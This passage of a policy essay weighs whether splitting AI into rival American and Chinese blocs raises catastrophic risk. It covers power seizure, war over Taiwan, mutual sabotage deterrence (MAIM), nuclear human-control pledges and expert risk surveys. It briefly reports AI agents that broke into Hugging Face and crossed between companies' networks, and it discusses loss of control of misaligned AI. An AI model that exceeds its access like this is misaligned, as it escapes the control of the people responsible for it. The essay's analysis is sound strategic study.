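The main objection to relying on a rival bloc is that rivalry gives each government a reason to take control of its own AI industry. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to build superintelligence would have to build it quickly and secretly, without public input. The few people who controlled the superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. If a democracy won such a race to protect itself from a foreign dictatorship, its own citizens could lose their freedom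 as a result.

Plans for centralising AI already exist. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme to build AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that a government project could take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, even without a formal ban. One argument for such a project is that companies may be unable to protect their models from foreign spies without government help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led project with allies, which could get the best chips first. It acknowledges that this might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one.

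So far the United States has not merged its AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Having several firms let one of them refuse in public, but it also gave the government another supplier.

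In June 2026 Trump said the US government might also take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that one proposal would have OpenAI donate shares to a public wealth fund. Anthropic did not take part. The idea has little to do with China. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of making the public "a partnership in this revolution" and that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that people demand political control of every major new technology, whether for security, jobs or sharing wealth. Rivalry adds to these demands but doesn't explain them all.

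In China the state already has much more control. Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that government money is reshaping how technology companies raise funds. China Money Network's *Beijing's Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China's Innovation Landscape* (2026) puts the state-linked share of private equity capital at over 90% in 2022, up from 79% a year earlier. Most of that increase came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off the current AI boom, so the AI race can't have caused much of it. The retreat of Western investors, partly a result of the wider split, is a more likely contributor.

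There is better evidence that rivalry has increased Beijing's control over AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) describes officials' meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about export limits and tougher penalties for technology theft. Worries about American models such as Mythos were one reason. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by late October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) quotes an account linked to state television as saying that companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". Officials now have a way to reward or punish a developer, even if they approve every application.

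Rivalry can also weaken people outside government who might object. GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, argues that when governments treat AI as a matter of national security, they work more closely with companies and listen less to civil society groups that warn about misuse. That makes a quiet seizure of power easier, though the United States and China started from very different places, since an American company can still sue its government and win, while a Chinese company has little hope of doing so.

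### Small states with two patrons

A state that can't build frontier models gains bargaining power from having two suppliers. Suppose the American AI stack is worth 10 to a small state, in arbitrary units, and the Chinese stack is worth 7. If only the American stack existed, Washington could demand concessions worth almost 10, such as military bases or votes at the United Nations. With both on offer, Washington could demand no more than 3, because the state would otherwise turn to China.

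This advantage shrinks once the state has committed itself. If switching to the Chinese stack meant a loss of 5, leaving would bring a net benefit of only 2, and Washington could demand up to 8. A patron can increase the loss from switching by insisting on exclusive loyalty, as the draft American letter to Pax Silica partners would have done.

Some states still deal with several patrons at once. GIGA found that Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan work with Chinese, Russian and Western AI interests, and that many African governments try to stay neutral. But it also warns that rivalry and trade barriers leave poorer countries highly dependent on whichever states lead.

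The strength of this check depends largely on whether the cheaper alternative stays good enough. Stanford FSI notes that if frontier models pull far ahead, an American-led stack could give Washington unprecedented influence. If open models stay competitive, most countries have less to fear from losing access. Stanford FSI also discusses a bargain in which the United States guarantees access to frontier AI in return for commitments on safety and security. Such a deal looks most feasible for countries with something to trade, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. A poor country with nothing that either bloc wants would gain little from the competition between them.

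### Firms, democracies and superpowers

People use the same argument about concentrated power to defend three different arrangements, which protect against different things.

| Arrangement | Seizure of power at home | Foreign users losing access | One state dominating the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several firms in one bloc | Some protection, if firms and courts stay independent | Little, since one government can order them all to stop | Little |
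| Several democracies with their own frontier models | Little directly, but allies could expose abuses and help restore democracy | Strong | Some |
| Two superpowers | None, and rivalry may raise the risk | Some, if neither demands exclusive loyalty | Strong only while the two are closely matched |

Of the three arrangements, having several firms in one bloc protects best against a coup at home, because competitors can expose each other's abuses and an army can buy from more than one supplier. But it does little to reassure foreigners. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, even though the laboratory belongs to a private company.

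Several democracies with their own models would come closest to the protection Bostrom describes. If a small group seized power in one of them, its citizens could flee to the others, which would have AI strong enough to resist. The democracies could also share warnings and test each other's models more easily than hostile superpowers can. But outside the United States, at most one democracy, France, has a developer near the frontier, and more developers would raise the risk of a harmful release. A cheaper version would be for the United States to give trusted democracies copies of its strong models that it could not later switch off.

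The argument that rival blocs check concentrated power is weakest for the current arrangement, in which the United States and China each have their own AI stack. Each country's AI makes it harder for the other to dominate the world. But China is already a one-party state, so the split protects many people from foreign rule while leaving more than a billion under a government they can't vote out.

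## War between AI blocs

A state strong enough to resist its rival can also fight it. A war between the United States and China could kill millions of people even if every AI system worked as its operators intended. Some argue that separate AI stacks make such a war more likely because they reduce what each side would lose by fighting and give a state that expects to fall far behind a reason to attack first. Others reply that depending on a rival also causes disputes, and that powers of similar strength deter each other.

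### What trade does to the risk of war

Before the First World War, many people believed that trade had made war between rich countries pointless. The writer Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that war would leave even the victor worse off. In 1914 Britain and Germany went to war although each was among the other's largest trading partners.

In 1996 the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that expected future trade affects a state's decision to go to war more than present trade does. A state that relies heavily on imports has much to lose by fighting if it expects them to continue, but it may prefer to fight while it still can if it expects its suppliers to cut it off. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States until Washington stopped the shipments in the summer of 1941. That December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to capture the oilfields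 of the Dutch East Indies.

Suppose peace is worth 100 to a state if trade continues and 40 if its rival cuts it off, while war is worth 60 after accounting for the damage. The state prefers war if it thinks the chance of continued trade is below one in three. If it learns to make everything at home, peace might be worth 80 whether or not the rival trades with it. War would also do it less harm and might be worth 70, but peace would still be better. Self-sufficiency therefore makes this state less likely to choose war, unless it raises the value of war above 80.

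Under Copeland's theory, a half-finished split may be more dangerous than either open trade or complete separation, and China is partway through one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent estimates that China's chip industry is still years behind, and Washington keeps tightening its export controls. But China has ordered few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy, which suggests it is not desperate for them. Chips are also less urgent than oil was, since a navy can operate for years with the computers it already has.

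### Taiwan's chip factories

China claims Taiwan, and the United States arms the island without saying whether it would fight for it. American AI companies depend on TSMC's factories there for most of their chips. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips. New factories in Arizona have since begun to reduce that share. Some commentators call Taiwan's factories a "silicon shield", because a war would probably wreck them and hurt both China and the United States.

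The split makes China less dependent on Taiwanese chips, which weakens one of its reasons not to attack the island. American rules already keep Huawei from using Taiwan's TSMC, so it relies mainly on SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. If a war stopped Taiwan's factories, American AI companies would lose most of their new supply and Chinese ones much less. A government in Beijing that feared losing the AI race might see some advantage in that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

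*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recommends making advanced chips in the United States to avoid the risks of relying on Taiwan. This would protect the chip supply for American AI if war came, but Beijing might conclude that Washington had less reason to defend the island. That would make an invasion more likely, though American forces might also be less likely to join the war.

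Even so, chips are a small part of this dispute. Beijing claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC opened in 1987, and it would gain little by capturing the factories. Japan could pump captured oil, but a captured chip factory would soon stop without foreign machines, parts and engineers. An invasion would also put China's wider trade at risk, and AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that the United States wants to "de-risk" that trade rather than end it. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said he did not support its independence, according to Xinhua. Those positions probably affect the chance of war more than which country makes the other's chips.

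### Dependence as a weapon

Trade restrains a state only if its partners don't use that trade against it. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states can do this, which they called "weaponized interdependence." Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained records from SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure.

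The AI supply chain has similar hubs, including Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the United States has used all three against China. China has hubs of its own, and in October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in chipmaking machines and missiles. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce.

Separate stacks would remove some of these economic weapons, such as chip controls, along with the resentment they cause. They would also leave governments with fewer ways to hurt each other without using force. If Washington could no longer punish China by withholding chips, it would have to choose between weaker penalties and military threats. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether governments use such controls mainly to answer aggression or to hold a competitor back. Washington uses its chip controls mainly to hold China back, so a completed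 split might ease relations a little in this respect.

### Striking before a rival pulls ahead

A preventive war is one a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The political scientist James Fearon described the underlying problem in 1995. Two states might both prefer a bargain to war, but the one growing stronger can't bind itself to honour the bargain once it no longer needs to.

AI could make this problem worse, because a decisive lead might arrive quickly and last indefinitely. Governments have considered preventive attacks over smaller threats. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

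In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman turn this danger against people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. If the prize is military domination, they argue, a rival that understands this has reason to attack before the project succeeds. It might hope that a limited strike on data centres, with conventional or cyber weapons, would not bring nuclear retaliation. They see three ways in which a race might avoid provoking such an attack:

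- The rival doesn't realise what is at stake. But then it isn't racing, and the main reason to race disappears.
- The leader hides its progress. A project of that size would be hard to hide, because it needs so much power, equipment and staff.
- The rival thinks it can win. That requires a close race, which leaves nobody time for safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma for the United States. If China can steal the project's results, the United States gains little from being first, but if China can't, it has more reason to attack.

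The argument assumes that leaders believe in superintelligence and act rationally on that belief. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that they would. Officials may dismiss the technology as science fiction until someone builds it. Cyberattacks may not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless computing. But the paper also points out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and argues that a strike would be most likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

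### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Their argument runs as follows:

1. One state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals expect to be in danger whatever happens. If the state loses control of the system, everyone is at risk, and if it keeps control, it can dominate them.
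3. The rivals find out about the project through spying.
4. They sabotage it before it succeeds.
5. Each state can foresee this, so none of them makes the attempt.

A rival state would start by sabotaging an AI project covertly. Hackers or bribed insiders could corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, and the developer might blame ordinary faults, since large training runs often go wrong. If that didn't work, the rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the site, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also think a state could not protect its project by building it underground, because construction would take three to five times as long, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and be vulnerable to sabotage throughout.

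They say great powers are already in this situation, but that it has to be maintained. They recommend that states explain in advance how they would respond to each kind of project, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. States should also build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that separate everyday AI services from dangerous projects. Finally, they want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

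### Whether the threat would work

To deter a government from an AI project, its rival has to notice the project in time, be able to stop it, and seem willing to try. If the chances of these are 70%, 60% and 50%, the project has only a 21% chance of being stopped, which an ambitious government might accept. There is a further 14% chance that the rival notices and attacks but fails, which risks war without stopping the project.

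A dangerous AI project is harder to detect than missiles were. Barnett and Scher write that rivals can probably see a good deal while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. Rivals also have to recognise when a project becomes dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI systems that do AI research with no human help, and coding agents already do much of the engineering. A spy would have to tell a laboratory that relies heavily on AI from one that has handed over the work entirely, which might be difficult even for the laboratory's own staff. Splitting into blocs makes detection harder, because countries that buy fewer chips from each other and exchange fewer engineers learn less about each other's projects.

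Stopping a project may be harder still. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, delayed Iran's nuclear programme but didn't end it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities have not succeeded so far. An AI developer can also keep copies of a half-trained model in several places. Barnett and Scher point out that MAIM requires AI companies to have security good enough to keep out criminals but poor enough to let in rival governments.

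A separate stack could upset that balance, because a country that makes its own chips and writes its own software gives its rival fewer chances to tamper with them. *Against racing to AGI* favours deterrence because it slows both sides down, but warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Separation might also make the cyberattacks that were still possible more tempting, because they would be less likely to spread back to the attacker.

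The third doubt is whether anyone would believe the threat. A training run becomes dangerous gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion, so a leader could always wait another week before attacking. Still, nuclear-armed states can make limited attacks on each other. In May 2025, India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan, and the fighting ended within days.

Barnett and Scher, whose institute wants an international halt to frontier AI, rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium in a world of mutual sabotage and high in one where companies develop it much as they do now. They rate the risk of war as high in the first world and medium in the second. MAIM might therefore lower the risk of losing control but raise the risk of war.

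Katzke and Futerman start from the same fear of attack and conclude that rivals should agree to hold back. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, so it builds one. If inspections cut the chance of China building one to 5%, the United States would hold back, even if neither government cared about humanity as a whole. MAIM needs much the same inspections, so even governments that prefer threats have a reason to develop them.

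### Two great powers or several

In 1964 political scientists disagreed about whether a world with two great powers was more stable than one with several. Karl Deutsch and David Singer thought several powers were more stable. With two powers, every quarrel is between the same opponents, whereas five powers form ten pairs, so a country's opponent on one issue may be its partner on another. Each power also has to divide its attention among several rivals, which makes any one arms race less likely to run out of control.

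Kenneth Waltz thought a world with two great powers was safer than one with several. Each of the two knows the other is its main threat and watches it constantly, so miscalculation is less likely. Each also relies on its own strength and can survive the loss of an ally. In 1914, when Europe had several great powers, Germany felt it had to stand by Austria-Hungary, and a quarrel in the Balkans became a world war.

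The Cold War ended without a direct war between the superpowers, which fits Waltz's view, but it is a single case, and nuclear weapons may explain it better. Today's AI blocs also differ from his superpowers because the United States can't easily do without Taiwan while its AI companies depend on the island's factories.

Perry World House counts three nuclear "peers" (the United States, China and Russia) rather than two, and doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to them. Russia has no leading AI company. If it feared that American or Chinese AI would one day find its submarines and mobile missiles, it could threaten to sabotage either country's AI projects while having none of its own to lose. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would therefore not be mutual for Russia, which would have to be deterred in some other way.

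### What governments have said about human control

A state that fears a surprise attack may be tempted to let machines respond faster than people can. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are falling further behind.

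The United States and China have both said that humans must stay in control, but in different words, and not always in writing.

| Date | Source | Form | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Written, in both governments' accounts | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2025 | China | Written, in a white paper | "All relevant weapons systems" |
| May 2026 | United States | Written, in a report to a nuclear treaty conference | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
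| November 2026 | Xi | Remarks, in China's written account | AI in general |
| November 2026 | Bessent | Television interview | Military decisions that use AI |

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that Biden and Xi agreed that any choice to use nuclear weapons should stay in human hands. China's official summary echoed this, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The joint statement is loosely worded and doesn't commit either side to any particular way of maintaining that control. News coverage made it sound firmer, as in The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

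The American report of 2026 goes further because it covers the information that reaches the president. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If software had done his job and passed the warning on, a human would still have made the final decision, as the 2024 statement requires, but would have based it on false information.

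The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements about human control of nuclear weapons from all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and from India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea. The association found no agreed definitions or limits on AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear states about applying the principle. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't fill that gap, though he insisted that competition over AI would not affect the understanding.

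The split in commercial AI has little direct effect here, since the two countries never shared military warning systems, but it makes each side more suspicious of what the other's systems can do. Perry World House still considers this one of the more promising areas for agreement. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so rules that governments agree on now would stay relevant for years, even if the models changed every few months.

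## The assumptions that decide the balance

People who agree on the facts about the split can still disagree about whether it makes a catastrophe more likely, because they have different beliefs about which dangers matter most and how rivals behave. The two-bloc model shows which of those beliefs affect the answer, and how much each would have to shift to change it.

### Where the balance tips

Suppose a single worldwide stack has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Let w be the share of that danger that is weakest-link, where one bloc's failure is enough, and let the rest be best-shot, where both must fail. (Local risks drop out, because at equal safety the split doesn't change the average harm they do.) For two blocs,

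Total risk = w × weakest-link risk + (1 − w) × best-shot risk

If a single AI stack and each of two rival blocs all have a 5% chance of failing, and the blocs fail independently, the risk from splitting is 9.75% when one bloc's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe (weakest-link) and 0.25% when both must fail (best-shot). The total risk is an average of these two figures, with weight w on the weakest-link risk. When w is 0.3, the total is 3.1%, so the split is safer than the single stack. When w is 0.7, it is 6.9%, so the split is more dangerous. The two worlds are equally risky when w is 0.5.

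The table gives this threshold under other assumptions. The split raises total risk whenever w is above the figure shown.

| Assumption | Independent failures | Common-cause share of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each bloc is as safe as the single stack (5%) | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Rivalry raises each bloc's chance of failure to 7% | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Separate development lowers it to 4% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Equal safety, but the split adds a 1% risk of catastrophic war | 0.39 | 0.30 |
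| Equal safety, but a leader without rivals adds 2% to the single stack's risk | 0.71 | 0.93 |

If two rival blocs are each as safe as a single bloc would be, the split raises catastrophic risk when the weakest-link share is above half, because the second bloc adds as much weakest-link risk as it removes best-shot risk. If rivalry makes each bloc less safe, both kinds of risk rise, so the split can raise catastrophic risk even when that share is below half.

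Similarity between the blocs' models makes changes in safety matter more, but doesn't by itself favour splitting or a single stack. When two blocs tend to fail together, the second adds few new failures and gives little protection when the first fails. The comparison then depends mostly on whether each bloc is more or less careful than the single stack would have been. With a common-cause share of 0.8, raising each bloc's chance of failure by a tenth lowers the threshold to 0.28, and cutting it by a tenth raises the threshold to 0.81.

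If each bloc's chance of failure changes enough, the value of w doesn't affect whether the split raises or lowers risk. With a common-cause share of 0.5, the split is worse for every mix of dangers if rivalry doubles that chance to 10%, and better for every mix if the chance falls to 3%.

The overall level of danger hardly affects the threshold. If the blocs are independent and equally safe, the threshold is one half whether the single stack's risk is 1% or 20%. Two people who disagree greatly about how dangerous AI is may therefore agree on whether splitting it raises or lowers the risk.

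### What the split is compared with

All these thresholds compare two blocs with one stack. An open market would already contain the same American and Chinese laboratories, so splitting it would add few new sources of failure. If w is 0.6 and the split lowers the common-cause share from 0.5 to 0.1, the total risk rises only from 5.4% to 5.8%. If the split also raised each bloc's chance of failure from 5% to 7%, the total would reach 8.1%. The change in risk from splitting an open market therefore depends almost entirely on how the split affects safety.

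Barnett and Scher rated four possible worlds on each route to catastrophe. "Lock-in" here means a harmful state of affairs that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| World | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt to frontier AI | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US project aiming for global control | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies compete under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
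| States deter each other by sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These two researchers favour a halt, but their judgements show how much the answer depends on what the split is compared with. Someone who compares today's competition with the halt will see large risks in the split. Compared with the US project, today's competition carries more risk of misuse but less risk of war and lock-in.

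A joint project is harder to rate because none exists. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls such a project the most desirable feasible proposal, but raises concerns that it would be bureaucratic, make worse decisions and concentrate power.

### Which route is likeliest

The best recent evidence on the routes to catastrophe comes from the Delphi study, in which Saeri and colleagues collected experts' estimates in three rounds and showed them each other's reasoning between rounds. The experts estimated that, if companies and governments took no new precautions, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 would be 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, 18% from centralised power and about 17% from misaligned AI.

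Those numbers allow a rough estimate of w. Weapons are mostly a weakest-link danger, and centralised power is mostly best-shot if the other bloc can hold out. If misaligned AI is also weakest-link, w is 38/56, or about 0.68. If it is best-shot, w is 21/56, or about 0.38. At equal safety, whether the split helps depends on how misaligned AI is classified. If rivalry raises each bloc's chance of failure to 7%, both estimates are above the threshold, so the split is worse either way.

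A misaligned system is a best-shot danger only if the other bloc can contain it or do without it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July crossed from one company's network into another's, and a national border would not have stopped them. The break-in is some evidence for the higher figure, though it was nowhere near a catastrophe.

This estimate is crude, partly because the categories overlap. Experts rated only the risks they knew, and people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than others. The study's 95% confidence intervals were 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12% to 25% for centralised power.

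Other surveys don't narrow the range much. In an older one, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 75 researchers assumed that an AI catastrophe had happened and divided the probability among possible causes. The median researcher gave half of it to misaligned systems taking control, but for every scenario, at least one respondent put its share at 70% or more. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise reports that expert views on loss of control range from implausible to likely.

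Concern has shifted towards takeovers by people. In February 2026, 43 of 59 respondents to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* wanted more effort on that danger, while on average respondents leaned slightly towards less effort on misaligned AI. These answers show where respondents thought extra work would help, not which danger they thought most likely. A critic objected that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views and had given them memos promoting this priority. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

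The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July, and 70% said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). An official who gives most weight to that risk should put w well above a half.

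### Safety effort, similarity and warnings

The answer depends most on how rivalry affects safety, which nobody has measured. The race models suggest that rivalry is harmful, though competition among American companies may matter more for now than rivalry between blocs. In the Delphi study, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at 17%, falling to 7% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. This was one of the largest drops, which may mean experts think racing is fairly easy to control, though Saeri and colleagues note that higher starting estimates also have more room to fall.

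Officials' attitudes give another reason to doubt that racing is inevitable. More than half of the American practitioners surveyed for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) put the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI at or above the level they consider acceptable, and they leaned towards caution over speed. According to the foreword, this caution has not yet moved institutions to act. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, supported the survey.

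Strong models tend to make the same mistakes, so the common-cause share is probably well above zero. That strengthens whatever effect rivalry has on safety, whether good or bad. The figure of 0.5 is still a guess.

Lost warnings count against the split only if the information would have been shared without it. Much of it probably would not have been, since companies and governments share little about incidents even within their own countries. A single leader could force every company to disclose incidents, so the split loses more warnings compared with a world under one leader than compared with an open market. Warnings also depend on visible signs of danger, and the American practitioners disagreed about whether a loss of control would be noticeable before it was too late.

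### Whether leaders can deliver a deal

If an agreement halved each bloc's chance of failure to 2.5%, the split would be at least as safe as the single stack, whatever the mix of dangers. If half the risk came from common causes, a cut to about 3.4% would be enough. An agreement can therefore reverse the case against the split, but only if it covers the work that causes the danger.

In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal collected 362 responses for the Council on Foreign Relations between April and June 2026. The largest group thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding international rules. But more than 80% expected AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. Most respondents lived in North America, and few came from the countries that such a deal would leave out.

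More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. If they are right, the leaders may act only after the first failure. That would be too late for a weakest-link danger unless the failure was small. So far, Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk but not to any limit on AI development.

### Speed and the size of the lead

Fast progress makes every version of the problem more dangerous. In Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI will have killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 1% if AI improves slowly and 5% if it improves rapidly. Forecasters with opposite views on the overall danger agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

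The speed of AI progress also affects whether a rival bloc can respond to another bloc's failure. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, if progress is fast and concentrated enough, the first project to build AGI could determine what happens to everyone else. A rival bloc could then neither resist a tyrant nor contain a runaway system, so dangers that looked best-shot would become weakest-link, and avoiding them would depend on every bloc avoiding failure. If progress is slow and the blocs stay close in capability, the rival can still serve as a backup.

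Among the Council on Foreign Relations' respondents, 46% expect two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expect dozens. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal explain that one camp expects progress to keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power, while the other expects breakthroughs to make frontier models cheap.

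Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman use such uncertainties to describe eight possible "AI worlds". According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of their article, they ask whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier or focusing on spreading AI through its economy. They warn against relying on one assumption. If China mostly wants to spread AI, for example, an American sprint starts a race that China had not joined.

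Roussel and colleagues found that a smaller advantage for the winner, or doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, makes a moratorium easier to justify on selfish grounds. *Against racing to AGI* questions the value of winning the race, because several independent dangers, such as misuse, could strike long after someone has built AGI. Winning, or even solving alignment, would not remove them.

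### Trust in a single leader

The safety case for a single stack is fragile because it assumes that the stack's leader will be careful and benevolent. In the table, an additional 2% chance that an unchallenged leader abuses its position raises the threshold to 0.71 with independent failures and 0.93 with a common-cause share of 0.5, above the higher of the two rough estimates of w.

The evidence for trust is weak. The June directive shows that Washington will cut off even allies who helped to test a model. Forecasting Research's median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI improves rapidly, two of the eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The United States is one of the eight, but the forecast is not about any particular country. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that the quality of the institution governing a dominant project would matter enormously,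 because power corrupts, and that having several projects could remove much of that worry.

### Three coherent positions

**One cautious leader** is the position that suits people who fear pathogens and racing more than tyranny. Barnett and Scher trace their US project scenario to stories told by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, though Amodei's recent proposals also include slowing down and coordinating with China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a gentler version, in which the allied project would get the best chips first. Licensed firms in participating states could buy those chips later, and private developers could still build smaller models or build on the project's models.

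Holders of this view have to explain how the world gets to a single winning project. Until one project wins, two blocs are still racing, which risks sabotage and war. Forethought adds that merging the Western projects might provoke China to blockade Taiwan, and that slowing down at the crucial moment might be politically harder for a project justified by the need to beat China.

**A managed two-bloc world.** Others also fear weakest-link dangers but doubt that the United States or China will accept the other's leadership. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and proposes delaying superintelligence until researchers can control it. The two countries could bring other developers into the agreement, partly by offering security and access to computing power, or suppress projects that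 stayed outside. Katzke and Futerman also want the two powers to hold back together, while Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on threats.

This view assumes that leaders can bind their own companies and that inspectors can check the other side. Timing also matters, because some advances in AI could make reliable monitoring impossible. One drawback is that a binding treaty could leave frontier AI in fewer hands, as 43% of respondents in Brandt and Segal's survey thought it would.

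**Many independent centres.** Narayanan and Kapoor prefer strong defences to restricting AI to a few developers, though they don't argue for hostile blocs. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed "defensive acceleration", which means investing heavily in technologies that favour defenders. Forethought also tentatively prefers several Western projects to one.

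People who want many centres must assume that weakest-link dangers are a small part of the total, or that defences can make them so. With five equally safe blocs, the threshold falls to about 0.22, whether their failures are independent or have a common-cause share of 0.5. Barnett and Scher doubt that defences can do enough, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to stop. Adequate defence is more plausible against hacking.

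### Partial splits

Governments have options other than one stack and complete separation. Brandt and Segal asked separately how concentrated frontier AI would be and how coherent its rules would be, and either can change without the other.

Separate chip supplies with shared testing would be one of the safer combinations. An earthquake in Taiwan would not cut off both blocs' supplies, and each would still learn about dangerous abilities in the other's models. The main drawback is that inspectors would find it harder to count chips made in a closed domestic industry, so an agreement based on tests would work better here than one that limits computing power.

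The reverse, shared chips with separate testing, would leave both blocs exposed to the same hardware flaws and supply shocks. Washington would get sales records and a way to apply pressure, but neither bloc would learn much from the arrangement about the other's models.

Shared testing probably matters more than separate chips. If w is 0.4, diversity helps. If both blocs also have a 5% chance of failure and a common-cause share of 0.5, lowering that share to 0.1 cuts the total risk from 4.5% to 4.1%. If the blocs instead lost the tests and warnings that keep each one's chance of failure at 5% rather than 7%, the total risk would rise to 6.2%. Separate chips are unlikely to lower the common-cause share even to 0.1, because the models' training data would still overlap.

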